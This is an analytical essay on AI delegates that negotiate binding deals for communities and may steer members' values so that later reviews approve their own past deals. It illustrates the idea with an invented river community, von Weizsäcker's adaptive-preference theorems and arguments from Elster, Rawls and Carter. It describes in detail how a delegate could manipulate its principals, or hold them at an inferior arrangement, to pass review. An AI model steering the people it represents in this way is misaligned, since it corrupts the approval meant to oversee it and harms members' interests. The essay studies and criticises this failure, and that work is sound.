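# AI delegates that shape their members' values to fit past deals

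## How a representative's influence can keep its own deal popular

Large groups usually act through representatives. A union sends negotiators and a town elects a council, and the people they represent learn later what was agreed. Researchers have recently begun to build AI systems that do this work. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents with 746 people. The agents interview a person about a policy question and then argue that person's side in a discussion with other agents. *Habermolt* (2026) presents a public platform where AI representatives deliberate for people who cannot be there, and describes the platform's failure modes as "not yet well understood".

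One possible failure involves an AI system with more authority than these, a *delegate*, which a community has authorised to negotiate agreements that bind it and to keep them on its behalf. (Political theorists use the word more narrowly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, a delegate follows the voters' expressed wishes, while a "trustee" follows his or her own judgment.) The people a delegate represents are its *members*, and a *deal* is an agreement it has made with another party and that its members can later review.

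Members can't sit through a long negotiation, and many couldn't follow it if they did. Much of the justification for a deal therefore has to come from *later approval*, in which the members look at the deal in a vote, a survey or a formal review and accept it. But the delegate may go on talking to them in the years between the signing and the review. If it moves their values towards the terms it accepted, their acceptance no longer shows that the deal serves them. *Self-confirming drift* is a change in members' values that the deal or the delegate causes and that makes the deal look better.

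### An invented community

In this invented example, ten thousand people live along a river. They have an old claim to its upper reaches, which a city downstream disputes. Many of them care about the claim for its own sake. Their delegate gives up the claim, and in return the city guarantees them a fixed share of the water from a reservoir in the next valley. When the deal is signed, 60% of members approve of it. It comes up for review after ten years and continues only if at least 55% approve then.

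In year ten, 61% approve and the deal stands. Anyone who sees 60% followed by 61% in the record will probably conclude that opinion hardly moved.

Now suppose someone could rerun the decade under different conditions and put the same terms to the same people at the end of it.

| What happens during the ten years | Approval in year ten | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No deal in force, no delegate | 44% | – |
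| Deal in force, delegate silent | 50% | 6 points (adaptation) |
| Deal in force, delegate gives balanced information | 53% | 3 points (information) |
| Deal in force, delegate acts as it did | 61% | 8 points (steering) |

The first row has no deal, so the 44% are the members who would accept the terms if offered them. That figure reflects *natural evolution*, the way members' values would have changed had the delegate done nothing. In this story, a generation grows up more attached to the river than its parents were, and support for trading the river away falls by 16 points. The deal and the delegate together add 17 points, so the record looks flat.

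Six of the 17 points come from living with the deal, as people plan their gardens and businesses around the reservoir and grow fond of what they have. Another 3 come from information. The delegate could have published the flow records, including those from a dry summer when the reservoir held up and the river did not, along with facts against the deal, such as what the city has earned from the upper river. In this case the full picture helps the deal a little, but it could just as well have hurt it.

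The last 8 points need more explanation. The delegate also answers members' everyday questions about water, and over the years it has settled on remarks that members like. It mentions the trout in the reservoir to people who fish, and the guarantee to people who worry about money. It rarely brings up the upper river, and as the review approaches it describes the vote as a choice between keeping the guarantee and reopening an old dispute. All of these statements may be true. *Steering* is influence chosen because it raises approval of the deal rather than because it informs members. A rough test is whether the delegate would have sent the same message if the message had lowered approval by the same amount.

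The steering determines the outcome of the review. With balanced information and no steering, approval would have been 53%, and the deal would have lapsed, 200 votes short. Even a quarter of the steering would have been enough to save it. The community observes only the 61%. The other three figures describe how the decade would have gone under different conditions, and they are hard to estimate.

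The split also depends on the order of the steps. The 3 points are the effect of balanced information on people who already live with the deal. The same information might move people without a deal by 1 point or by 5, which would change the parts but not the total of 17. The comparison between the last two rows matters most for the review because it compares the delegate's actual conduct with better conduct in the same circumstances.

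### Values that depend on what they judge

Adaptation and steering are both possible because what people want depends partly on the arrangements they live under, a dependence that economists long assumed away. Preferences are *endogenous* when they are partly a product of the institutions and choices that people use them to judge. *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles 1998), a survey of how markets and other economic institutions affect what people value, argues that if a policy changes preferences, nobody can coherently evaluate it without taking that change into account.

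Bowles defines preferences broadly, as "reasons for behavior". They include values, habits and commitments as well as tastes, and together with a person's beliefs and abilities they explain what the person does. He also separates a change in preferences from a change in behaviour alone. By year ten, some members may vote for the deal because they have paid for pipes to the reservoir and ending it would cost them money. These members care about the upper river as much as ever, so their preferences haven't changed. A changed preference would show up in other situations too, such as in how a member feels about somebody else's river. In the invented figures, all 6 points of adaptation are changes in values, but a real survey would probably find a mixture of both kinds of change.

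*Adaptive* preferences are a narrower category of preferences that have shifted toward what a person already has or can get. The philosopher Jon Elster, who compares them to the fable of the sour grapes, uses the term critically, while the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker uses it neutrally. So it is disputed whether the 6 points should count in the deal's favour.

Bowles reports one of several explanations for such shifts, Leon Festinger's theory of dissonance. According to this theory, people try to make their opinions fit what they find themselves doing. Festinger's example is a factory worker who becomes a foreman, starts giving orders, and fairly soon holds a foreman's opinions. Bowles also cites an experiment in which Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks for less than four hours. The participants' attitudes changed even on matters remote from the tasks,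 such as the individual's relation to society, although nobody had mentioned those matters.

Bowles admits that little of the evidence he surveys would convince a determined sceptic. He also thinks that, where studies exist, unplanned influences look at least as powerful as deliberate ones such as advertising or indoctrination. So although steering outweighs adaptation in the invented example, the reverse could easily be true in a real community. However, an AI system that talks to each member individually is not much like 1990s advertising, and a little steering is enough to change the result of a close vote.

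### How steering differs from other faults

A delegate can also fail its members in a simpler way, by misreporting what they want. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the leanings of the underlying model during a debate. A delegate that drifted like this would argue for views its members don't hold.

A delegate can also correctly predict what its members want and override it. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, simulated this with a hundred invented American voters. They asked language models first to predict how each voter would vote, then to decide which vote would serve that voter best, giving most weight to the long term. On contested issues, the second method moved votes towards the model's own position, meaning the one it took when it had no voter to represent. For GPT-4o, agreement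 with that position rose from 63% to 83%. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. On questions where experts largely agree, the same method moved votes towards the experts, so overriding people's wishes isn't always against their interests, though it is still different from representing those wishes.

Both faults leave the members' values unchanged, so in a review the members can compare what they got with what they wanted. Steering is harder to catch because it changes the values that members apply in the review.

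Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, describes an AI delegate as a system that chooses for someone else under an objective U, which need not match that person's welfare W. The downside of delegation is the divergence D = U − W. An honest delegate reduces the divergence by bringing U closer to W. But if the people checking the delegate infer W from later approval, the delegate can make the divergence look smaller by changing what members approve of. Perrier's definition of W rules this out in theory, because welfare depends partly on how a preference came about, and satisfying an induced preference is not worth the same as satisfying one that a person formed freely. But a ballot doesn't record how a preference came about, so the vote count can't be used to distinguish the two methods.

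A serious objection is that every representative shapes the people it represents. Disch (2012), in *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox*, argues that acts of representation help create the interests that legislators claim only to stand for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "constructivist" school of thought with similar views. If the constructivists are right, the members never had values that no representative had influenced, and there is no special reason to treat the 44% as their true opinion.

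That seems correct, but the case against steering doesn't depend on members having a true opinion. The 44% is only a baseline for comparison. The objection is that the delegate chose its influence by the effect on support for its own past deal. A representative who argues for a deal and also passes on the bad news about it shapes opinion too, and the 3 points of information in the example are influence of that kind. Kanwal and Tran (2026) take a similar position in *Constructive Alignment*, a proposal for governing the effects of AI on what people want. They think it implausible to stop AI systems from influencing preferences at all, and ask instead which kinds of influence are acceptable.

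### Why a delegate is well placed to steer

A long relationship gives one party a motive and the means to change what the other wants, a point Bowles makes about firms that employ people for life. An AI delegate that serves a community for ten years is in a similar position, with some advantages that no employer had.

To bargain well, a delegate has to learn what its members value, including what they would give up first. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours models with this knowledge of individuals, but acknowledges that it also lets a model tailor its persuasion to one person's values and weak points. The paper uses the term "preference laundering" for when a system's own objectives gradually become the user's wishes. For a delegate, the objective would be to keep its deal in place.

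The delegate also talks to members often. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people who interact with AI for longer and in more personal ways are more likely to find it persuasive. Much of this influence is harmless or useful, and manipulation is hard to detect, so after ten years of friendly and mostly helpful conversation, members may not realize that some of it influenced them.

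A representative can also influence its members through how it words the choice. Kanwal and Tran recall experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that described the same medical treatment in two ways. People favoured it more when told the chance of surviving than the chance of dying, although the probabilities were identical. "Keep the guaranteed water" and "give up the river for good" could likewise describe the same vote.

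Finally, members judge the delegate by the result of the review. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge uses the term "anticipatory representation" for politicians who focus on what voters will reward at the next election rather than what they promised at the last one. A delegate facing a review has the same reason to predict its members' opinions, and it has ten years to influence those opinions before the review.

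A study by Anthis and colleagues provides some evidence against this effect. Participants changed their policy views after an AI agent had represented them, but they changed them more after joining the discussion themselves. However, those agents had no earlier deal to defend.

A delegate can steer its members without setting out to manipulate anyone. Steering is influence "chosen because" it raises approval, and a training procedure can do the choosing. Suppose the operators adjust the system every few months, keeping whichever style of message leaves members most satisfied in surveys, and some of the survey questions concern the deal. Messages that make people comfortable with the deal survive. By year ten the delegate is steering although nobody planned it, and an investigator who looked only for bad intentions might miss it. Kanwal and Tran describe the general mechanism, in which the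 system becomes part of the process that generates the signals it is supposed to optimise.

The evidence for this failure comes from separate cases, each showing one part of the process. Economic theory explains how people come to prefer what they have, without involving a representative. Studies of laws and legislators track opinion after a decision, but the persuaders are human. Experiments with chatbots measure how much a conversation changes people's views when the chatbot has no deal of its own to protect. It is still unclear whether these parts would combine as they do in the invented community, and in roughly the same proportions.

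## Von Weizsäcker's theorem: when people come to prefer what they have

The river community's 6 points of adaptation count in the deal's favour only if a change in values can help to justify whatever caused it. Welfare economics, the study of which arrangements leave people better off, provides the strongest argument that it can.

Welfare economists usually judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies the preferences of the people who live under it. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares preferences that depend on the arrangement to a measuring rod whose length depends on the table it measures. He thinks economists assumed fixed preferences for so long because they saw no other way to keep people's own wishes as the standard. He proposes studying how preferences change with the arrangement. If they change in a known and regular way, they may still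 be useful for comparing arrangements.

Von Weizsäcker published a first version of the idea in 1971, with a proof that covered only two goods. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) recalls that many theorists believed the result would fail for more than two goods, and that nobody followed it up. He then extended it to any number of goods. In *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2024) presents the theory at book length and argues that the experimental evidence against fixed preferences fits it.

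### Induced preferences, adaptive preferences and improvement sequences

*Induced* preferences are the ones people settle into if their circumstances stay the same for long enough. In the simplest version of the model, settling takes one period, so a person's preferences this year depend only on what they consumed last year.

Preferences are *adaptive* if getting used to an option never turns a person against it. More exactly, if people who are used to X prefer Y to X, then people who are used to Y also prefer Y to X. In von Weizsäcker's example, someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris still prefers Paris after moving there. Someone with *anti-adaptive* preferences might long for Berlin soon after arriving in Paris. Fixed preferences also meet the definition of adaptive, so the standard theory is a special case.

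When preferences are adaptive, people used to A may prefer A while people used to C prefer C. An economist who respects both judgements seems to have no advice except to stay put. Von Weizsäcker gets around this with the *improvement sequence*, a series of changes in which people prefer each new option to the previous one, judging by the values they hold when they take the step. People may refuse to jump from A to C but accept a series of smaller steps, because their preferences change on the way. If such a sequence leads from A to C and none leads from C to A, C is in a sense better.

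### A worked example

Suppose the river community's terms differ only in how many days a month a household can use the upper river and how many tanks of guaranteed reservoir water it gets each week. Terms A give each household 4 days and 1 tank. Terms C give each household 2 days and 5 tanks. All members are alike.

Members don't want to be short of either thing, so they rate terms with r river days and t tanks by a shortage score, w/r + (1 − w)/t, and prefer the lower score. The weight they put on the river, w, comes from habit. It equals the river days they are used to, divided by the sum of those days and the tanks they are used to. Under A this is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. The rule simplifies a two-good example that von Weizsäcker works out. The table also includes terms B, with 3 days and 2 tanks.

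| Members are used to | Weight on the river | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (4 days, 1 tank) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| B (3 days, 2 tanks) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| C (2 days, 5 tanks) | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.29 |

If A and C are the only options, members keep the one they have. Those used to A score C at 0.44 and A at 0.40, so they reject C. Those used to C reject A by a much wider margin.

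Terms B let members move from A to C in two steps that they welcome, although they would have refused to go there directly. Members used to A prefer B (0.37 against 0.40), and after a year of living with B they prefer C (0.38 against 0.40).

A series of steps that members welcome can't return to where it began, because each step raises the product of days and tanks. That product is 4 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C. To see why it rises, suppose someone offers r′ days and t′ tanks to members who are used to r and t. Under the scoring rule, they prefer the offer exactly when r/r′ + t/t′ is less than 2. Two positive numbers that add up to less than 2 have a product below 1, so r′ × t′ must be larger than r × t.

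### The theorem and its converse

Theorem 1 generalises this result. If preferences are adaptive, improvement sequences are never circular. The proof needs three assumptions:

- **Continuity:** a slight change in the options or in a person's preferences doesn't reverse a clear preference.
- **Non-satiation:** people prefer more of everything.
- **Regularity:** if two sets of preferences differ, their indifference curves (lines joining options that a person finds equally good) through any given point meet only at that point.

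With more than two goods, the theorem also requires that if people can get from one option to another through a distant third, they can get there through an option closer to both.

Theorem 2 goes in the opposite direction. Suppose no improvement sequence is circular and what people eventually choose from a given budget doesn't depend on their initial preferences. Then, given continuity and non-satiation, preferences are adaptive. There is also a fixed ranking of all the options, which economists can use as a measure that doesn't change when preferences do. One option ranks above another exactly when an improvement sequence leads from the second to the first. In the river example, options are ranked by the product of days and tanks.

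To get from this ranking to a claim about welfare, von Weizsäcker adds the Improvement Axiom. He assumes that people who can either stay where they are or follow an improvement sequence from there will choose the sequence, provided they expect that it won't bring them back to the start. He considers this a weak assumption, since people generally want improvements even when they know that their wants will change.

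The theorem assumes that goods come in continuously variable quantities, and it can fail without that assumption. Von Weizsäcker gives an example with three separate options, in which people used to the first prefer the second, people used to the second prefer the third, and people used to the third prefer the first. Every pair satisfies the definition of adaptive preferences, but the sequence leads back to the first option. Negotiators often choose between a few fixed packages, so the theorem's guarantee might not apply to a delegate's deals even if the delegate never steers anyone.

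### Preference entrepreneurs and stable institutions

Under a third theorem, if preferences are adaptive, people regret a project they approved beforehand only if they were mistaken about its costs or effects. This result requires further assumptions about citizens' rights and about how individual preferences combine.

They don't rule out projects, such as the jump from A to C, that a majority would reject beforehand and approve once they exist. Majority voting would never produce that jump, and von Weizsäcker thinks a society that decided everything by vote would stagnate for this reason. His remedy is the *preference entrepreneur*, who goes ahead expecting people to change their minds. In *The Normative Co-evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy* (2017), he names Steve Jobs as an example and doubts that Apple's new products would have survived a political decision. An older example,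 from his 2013 paper, is the potato. The Prussian kings had to press it on their subjects, who later preferred it to other staples.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, von Weizsäcker (2014) uses the same reasoning to argue that institutions can be stable and legitimate only if preferences are adaptive. If people regularly regretted the changes they had agreed to, they would stop agreeing to any. He even treats the long success of Western societies as a kind of proof that preferences are adaptive.

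That last step is weak. In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, the economist Christoph Vanberg points out that the argument compares adaptive preferences only with anti-adaptive ones, though other theories of behaviour might also fit fairly predictable conduct. He adds that institutions change all the time. Vanberg still finds adaptive preferences psychologically plausible. Studies of opinion before and after actual laws are a better test of them than the general record of the West.

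A delegate that signs terms C over its members' objections looks like a preference entrepreneur, and the members' later approval seems to vindicate it. One difference is that people who disliked the first iPhone didn't have to buy it, while a deal binds everyone. The table also shows that members would reject the jump from C back to A beforehand and approve of it afterwards. Once they are used to A, they score A at 0.40 and C at 0.44. Later approval therefore can't distinguish the jump up from the jump down. To tell them apart, a reviewer would have to ask whether members would have agreed to a series of smaller steps in the same direction, which is harder to answer than whether they like what they have now.

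### How a steering delegate could lead members in a circle

So far nobody in the example has tried to change anyone's mind. Von Weizsäcker restricts his 2013 model to the influence of a person's own past consumption, so preferences respond to what people have and not to an interested party. The following account of what happens without that restriction is an inference from his theorem, not a result he states.

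Suppose members have moved from A to B to C, approving each step, and the delegate now wants to bring back A, perhaps because the city needs the water and has offered the delegate an easier negotiation on something else. For a year, the delegate keeps bringing up the upper river in everyday conversation, along with what children miss by growing up without it. The weight members put on the river rises from 0.29 to 0.80. The delegate then holds a vote between A and C. Members now score A at 0.40 and C at 0.44, so they approve the change.

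After the vote, the delegate can stop talking to members, because they get used to A and habit alone keeps the weight at 0.80. They therefore approve of the change in the later review as well. Members have now approved each of the three changes both beforehand and afterwards, and they are back where they started.

They could end up even lower. Terms with 5% fewer days and tanks than A would score 0.42, which still beats C, so the same steering would get those terms approved in the same vote. An unsteered step always raises the product of days and tanks, but this step cuts it from 10 to about 3.6. Approval measures progress in the model only because members' weights come from living with the terms, so if the delegate can set the weights, approval measures what the delegate wanted.

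Von Weizsäcker describes a similar loop for people with anti-adaptive preferences. A man sells his piano for €500, misses it, and buys a similar one for €700. He agreed to both trades and is €200 poorer. Von Weizsäcker expects real preferences to be adaptive partly because such people would either learn from experience or lose out to those who exploited them. The members in the example have perfectly adaptive preferences, which would normally prevent such a loop, but steering makes it possible again. Their habit of preferring what they have does not protect them, because it makes the last review succeed.

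The circle also undermines the Improvement Axiom. People accept small improvements assuming that the steps won't lead back to where they started. If members learned that their delegate could lead them in a circle, they would have a reason to refuse good steps too.

A delegate that is only defending an old deal needs to keep members where they are, which takes much less influence than leading them in a circle. Suppose members live under A and would welcome B. If the delegate raises their weight on the river from 0.80 to 0.90, A scores 0.33 and B scores 0.35, and they turn B down. (Any weight above about 0.86 is enough.) They never find out that they would have gone on to prefer C. To an outsider this looks like ordinary attachment to a familiar arrangement, and each review confirms it. This is probably the more realistic of the two dangers, because the reviews in the river community concern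 a deal the delegate has already made.

### Inferior resting points and influence monopolies

Von Weizsäcker comes close to this second case when he drops the assumption that people end up with the same option wherever they start. They may then settle on an option that is better than anything near it but worse than something further away. In his example, the British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own way of financing health care, and he suspects that the three systems have different places in the fixed ranking. If so, two of the countries could do better by switching, but he doesn't expect a democracy to do so.

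This leads him to a test for advertising. He is not troubled by persuasion in general, and asks why the preferences people had before an advertisement should be the right ones. But he suggests that advertising might be illegitimate if it keeps people at an inferior resting point where they would not otherwise have stayed. Cigarette advertising could fail this test. The delegate that holds its members at A does fail it, because without the steering they would have moved on to B. Applying the test requires estimating what people would have chosen without the influence. The same comparison revealed the 8 points of steering in the river community's review.

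Von Weizsäcker later proposed a more general limit. He asks whether an influence is intentional, and whether it dominates or competes with others. Parents raising a child have an intentional and dominant influence, while an advertiser in a competitive market has an intentional influence that rivals can counter. He places manipulation close to intentional and dominant influence, though he notes that its results need not be bad. He concludes that changed preferences can still serve as a standard of welfare as long as the people influencing a citizen compete with each other, so that none has an "influence monopoly".

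A delegate that answers most of its members' questions about the deal may well have such a monopoly. If a training procedure selected its messages, its influence might not be intentional in the ordinary sense, but the lack of competition is enough to fail the criterion. So von Weizsäcker's theory supports counting the 6 points of adaptation, but it doesn't vindicate approval that a dominant delegate has steered. Critics of adaptive preferences reject counting those 6 points, particularly when the approval results from power.

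Competition might be too weak a requirement, though. A member who hears ten rival accounts of the deal may have no time to weigh them and may fall back on the one that sounds familiar. The resulting preference doesn't seem any more the member's own than one from a single source. People also need the time and ability to examine where their preferences came from, and hearing more accounts can make that harder.

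### Should a better end point override a refusal?

Vanberg also doubts the Improvement Axiom. A person may want each further step into drinking or smoking when it comes, yet refuse to start when looking ahead. Von Weizsäcker partly answers this by treating regular smoking as an inferior resting point and accepting that smokers may need outside help to leave it. His answer works if advertising pushed the smoker into the habit, but not if the smoker got there by steps that he or she preferred at the time, because in the model those steps would show that smoking is the better option.

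Vanberg's other main objection is that the ranking could be used to justify force. If C is better than A, and members used to A are mistaken about their interests, a policy maker could cite the ranking to impose C on them, much as a parent makes a child practise the piano. A delegate could give the same excuse for signing a deal that its members oppose. Vanberg contrasts two ways of taking individuals seriously. *Utility individualism* judges options by how well they serve people's true interests, while *choice individualism* requires that people make the choice themselves. On the second view, nobody needs a single correct ranking, and it doesn't matter whether preferences are adaptive.

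Von Weizsäcker puts limits on coercion. He insists that his theory does not argue for abolishing constitutional rights, and he values a free choice because the person made it, whatever caused it. In an election, for example, he thinks a ballot counts regardless of what led the voter to cast it.

This is a good rule for deciding whether a vote is valid. Under this rule, the river community's 61% vote keeps the deal in force, and officials can't discard ballots on suspicion that someone influenced the voters. But a valid vote can still be poor evidence that the deal serves the members.

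## When later approval does not count: Elster, Rawls and Williams

Von Weizsäcker would count the river community's 6 points of adaptation in the deal's favour, but Jon Elster would leave them out. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster asks why anyone should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if the society shaped those wants beforehand.

In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Suppose a utilitarian, who aims to satisfy as many wants as possible, has to decide who gets the grapes. Leaving the fox out seems harmless, because he doesn't want any. Elster objects that the fox stopped wanting them only because he was sure he would get none, so his indifference can't justify giving him none. The same goes for members who stopped caring about the upper river because they had lost it. Their indifference resulted from the trade, so it is weak evidence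 that the trade was good.

Elster applies the point to the Industrial Revolution. Suppose people were content with little beforehand because they couldn't imagine more, and afterwards their wants grew faster than their means. Elster argues that this change needn't be a loss if the earlier contentment was sour grapes, though a utilitarian would have to call it one. A reviewer who judges a change by people's satisfaction can therefore wrongly approve it or wrongly reject it.

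### Sour grapes and other changes of mind

People also change their minds after a decision for good reasons, so a rule that discounted every such change would be useless. Elster therefore defines sour grapes by its cause, which he calls a drive. It works without the person's awareness to relieve the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. A member who studies the flow records and comes to like the reservoir may reach the same opinion as a member with sour grapes, but by a different process.

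Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning by asking whether the change would reverse if the options returned. Suppose someone who prefers the city moves to the countryside and comes to prefer it. If living there taught them something, moving back to the city shouldn't undo the new preference, because they now know both. If the preference changes back after a while in the city, it was only an adaptation to their surroundings.

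By this test, the members in von Weizsäcker's model have not learned anything. Once used to terms C, they reject terms A, but they prefer A again after a single period back under it. Their preferences would look like sour grapes to Elster.

The real community could run the test by taking back the upper river for a few summers and suspending the guarantee. That would be expensive, and the result might be ambiguous, because members who had forgotten what the river was like would be learning about it again. The test can also miss steering. If a delegate has spent ten years persuading people that a wild river is nothing special, they may still think so after they get it back. Because their preference doesn't reverse, the test would mistake the steering for learning.

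Elster makes an exception for *character planning*, in which people set out to change what they want. Stoics and Buddhists do this when they train themselves to want only what they can have. Elster thinks sour grapes tends to lower the value people place on what is out of reach, while character planning usually raises the value they place on what is available. For example, a man in a disappointing marriage is engaging in sour grapes if he dwells on the faults of the women who turned him down, and in character planning if he teaches himself to notice his wife's good points.

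A survey could test for this difference by asking members to rate the river and the reservoir separately. But the delegate in the example talks about the trout in the reservoir and hardly mentions the river, so its members might look like successful Stoics even though none of them decided to change.

In manipulation, somebody else starts the change. The political theorist Steven Lukes argued that the most effective use of power is to shape people's wants so that they never complain. Elster doubts that rulers can do this as reliably as the argument requires. Oppressed people often resign themselves without any help, and rulers benefiting from that resignation doesn't show that they caused it. Likewise, an investigator in the river community should not attribute all 17 points that the delegate and the deal added to the delegate's steering just because the delegate benefits from them, since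 steering accounts for only 8.

A delegate can also change what its members want by influencing what they believe they can have, because sour grapes is a response to those beliefs. If it mentions now and then that the city would never reopen talks about the upper river, members who believe this will probably stop wanting the river of their own accord. Elster suggests that when people know they are free to choose otherwise, necessity can't have shaped what they want. The ten-year review is supposed to provide that freedom, but it does so only for members who think that voting no could get them the river back.

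The philosopher Donald Bruckner thinks critics of sour grapes dismiss too many preferences. He argues that an adaptive preference can be rational and worth acting on if the person endorses it on reflection. For example, a member who used to fish the upper river might now take his grandchildren to the reservoir. He knows he would never have bothered with the reservoir if the river had stayed open, but he has thought about it and is glad of the change. It would be odd to tell him that his preference doesn't count because of how it began.

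This defence would rescue some, perhaps most, of the 6 points. How many depends on what reflection involves, and Bruckner admits that his account of this needs more work. People can reflectively endorse foolish or inconsistent wants, yet requiring them to know everything about the alternatives would be too demanding. In the river community, reflection should at least cover how the preference came about. A steered member who reflects on facts the delegate selected, using values the delegate has spent years adjusting, may endorse the result as calmly as the fisherman does.

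### Rawls's two converts

Unlike the fox, who changes his own mind, the people John Rawls considers have been changed by somebody else. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) derives principles of justice from the original position, an imagined situation in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it or their own convictions. He argues that they would let others act for them when they can't manage for themselves, for instance as children or after a serious injury. Anyone who acts for another person in this way must be able to argue that the person, once able to reason, will agree that it was for the best.

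That sounds as if later approval justifies the act, but Rawls immediately denies that it is enough. He imagines two people in full possession of their reason who hold different religious or philosophical beliefs, and a psychological process that could convert each to the other's view. Somebody imposes the process on them against their wishes, and in time both sincerely accept their new beliefs. Rawls holds that nobody may treat them this way, even knowing that they will come to accept it.

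Rawls bases this on what people in the original position would want. They don't know what their convictions will turn out to be, but they want to protect them. So they would allow interference only where a person's reason or will has evidently failed or is missing. The person interfering would also have to follow the principles of justice and whatever he or she knows of the other's more permanent aims. Without such limits, Rawls warns, people could excuse almost any assault on someone's beliefs, provided it was likely to win that person's agreement afterwards.

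One convert would have been enough to make this point, but having two also shows something Rawls doesn't discuss. Each ends up sincerely accepting the belief the other has just given up, so their acceptance can't show which belief is better. Suppose the river community has a twin in another valley, whose delegate kept the upper river and turned down the guaranteed water. This delegate talks to its members about the river as persistently as the first talks about the reservoir, and after ten years 61% of them approve too. If the same method would have won approval for either deal, the votes don't help us choose between the deals.

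Rawls's converts resist, though, and nobody forced the river community's members to listen. Force probably makes the treatment more wrong, but it seems to matter less for whether the later approval counts. People who want to protect their convictions would presumably want to guard against methods they don't notice as well as ones they can fight. The delegate fails Rawls's conditions in any case, because its members are competent adults and, for many of them, attachment to the river was one of their more permanent aims.

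Rawls denies that the converts' later acceptance justifies converting them, but he doesn't claim that others may ignore their new beliefs. A state that respects freedom of conscience would have to respect those beliefs too. Likewise, the community can treat the 61% vote as binding and still hold that it doesn't excuse the delegate.

A critic could apply the argument to Rawls's own theory, in which people who grow up under just institutions acquire a sense of justice that leads them to support those institutions. Rawls counts this stability as a strength, but the critic could fairly ask why approval that a constitution fosters is harmless if approval that a delegate fosters is suspect.

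Part of Rawls's answer is that education has to obey the same limits as paternalism. More importantly, he doesn't use people's later approval to justify the institutions. He defends his principles by arguing that people would choose them in the original position, where no institution has influenced them. People's later support helps to show that just institutions can last. A delegate can give the same answer only if it can defend its deal on grounds other than its members' approval. In the river community, that approval was supposed to provide much of the justification.

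### Carter on consent after the fact

Rosemary Carter gave later consent a larger role than Rawls did and tried to say which kind is good enough. In *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), she calls an act paternalistic if it interferes coercively with someone mainly for that person's own good. In her view, people have a right against such interference but can give it up by consenting. Van De Veer's critical reply, *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), sets out her conditions. The consent may come before or after the act. People who never say anything also count as consenting if they are disposed to consent when asked or given a relevant piece of information.

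Carter adapted one of her cases from Rawls's pages on paternalism, and she sets a limit that he would recognise. Phipps-Morgan (2012) reports in *Autonomy and Paternalism* that, for Carter, the interference itself must not cause the consent. The person interfering may not brainwash the subject, distort their desires or beliefs, or withhold relevant information.

The river community's deal binds the 4,000 members who didn't approve of it at the signing. If the delegate signed for their good as well as everybody else's, the test on Carter's account is whether these particular people consent now. A 61% vote doesn't settle that, because a majority can't give up a right that belongs to someone else. If 1,000 of the 4,000 have come round while 900 early supporters have changed sides, the delegate still has no consent from the other 3,000. Even the consent of the 1,000 may not count if they never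 heard what the city has earned from the upper river.

Taken literally, Carter's limit excludes too much. Suppose a doctor gives a delirious patient a drug against her will, and afterwards she consents because it worked. The interference caused her consent, but by giving her a result she would have wanted anyway. If the drug had instead won her consent by making her easygoing, that consent should not count. Members who approve of the deal because the reservoir held up in a dry summer are like the patient who got well. The 6 points of adaptation are harder to classify, since the deal changed what those members want without anyone intending it. A strict reading of Carter would exclude them.

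Most philosophers who discussed Carter's proposal rejected it. Van De Veer found it mysterious that consent today could give up a right that somebody violated yesterday. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replies that consenting to something means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, and that people can take this attitude after an event as easily as before. The idea is still controversial. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, doubts that later consent can explain how consent might remain valid after someone tries to revoke it.

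A person can be glad of an outcome and still object to how it came about. Chwang discusses a case of Van De Veer's in which a gang knocks a man out, so that he misses a plane that later explodes. The man is very glad he missed it, but he can still demand compensation from the gang. Similarly, after a dry summer, a member may be glad of the reservoir and still think the delegate had no right to sign away the river. A review that only asks members whether they approve of the deal may miss this objection, so a reviewer who wants to know about consent should ask about the signing as well as the terms.

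Chwang's general strategy is to show that the problems with later consent also affect consent in advance. If a surgeon brainwashes someone into agreeing to tomorrow's operation, the agreement is worthless even though it comes before the operation. Chwang therefore looks for the problem in how the consent was caused rather than when it was given. Brainwashing bypasses a person's reasoning, whereas a pedestrian pulled back from an unsafe bridge can still make up his own mind about the rescue afterwards. Chwang gives more weight to an opinion the person held before the brainwashing than to the one it produced.

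Children often have no earlier opinion to go back to. Members who were eight at the signing are eighteen at the review, and they may have heard about the reservoir from the delegate for most of their lives. Chwang accepts normal upbringing and rejects cult indoctrination, but leaves open how to draw the line between them. Steering falls somewhere in the middle, because the delegate gives members true statements to reason with but selects them for their effect on the vote.

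A delegate might offer a bolder defence, that it was serving the people its members were going to become. Davies (2017) gives this idea some support in *Paternalism and Evaluative Shift*, where he argues that several objections to paternalism lose their force when someone's values will predictably change a great deal. One of his cases is a young person who would accept large losses in old age for small gains in youth. Stopping her protects someone who will later care about her old age, without claiming that her present values are mistaken. Davies regards this as a reason to intervene that other considerations can defeat.

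However, a delegate that changes its members' values can hardly cite that change as its reason for acting. Davies's argument applies only to a change that was coming anyway, and in the river community, members were naturally turning against the trade. A delegate that took the argument seriously would therefore have had a reason to keep the river.

### Williams on power that produces its own acceptance

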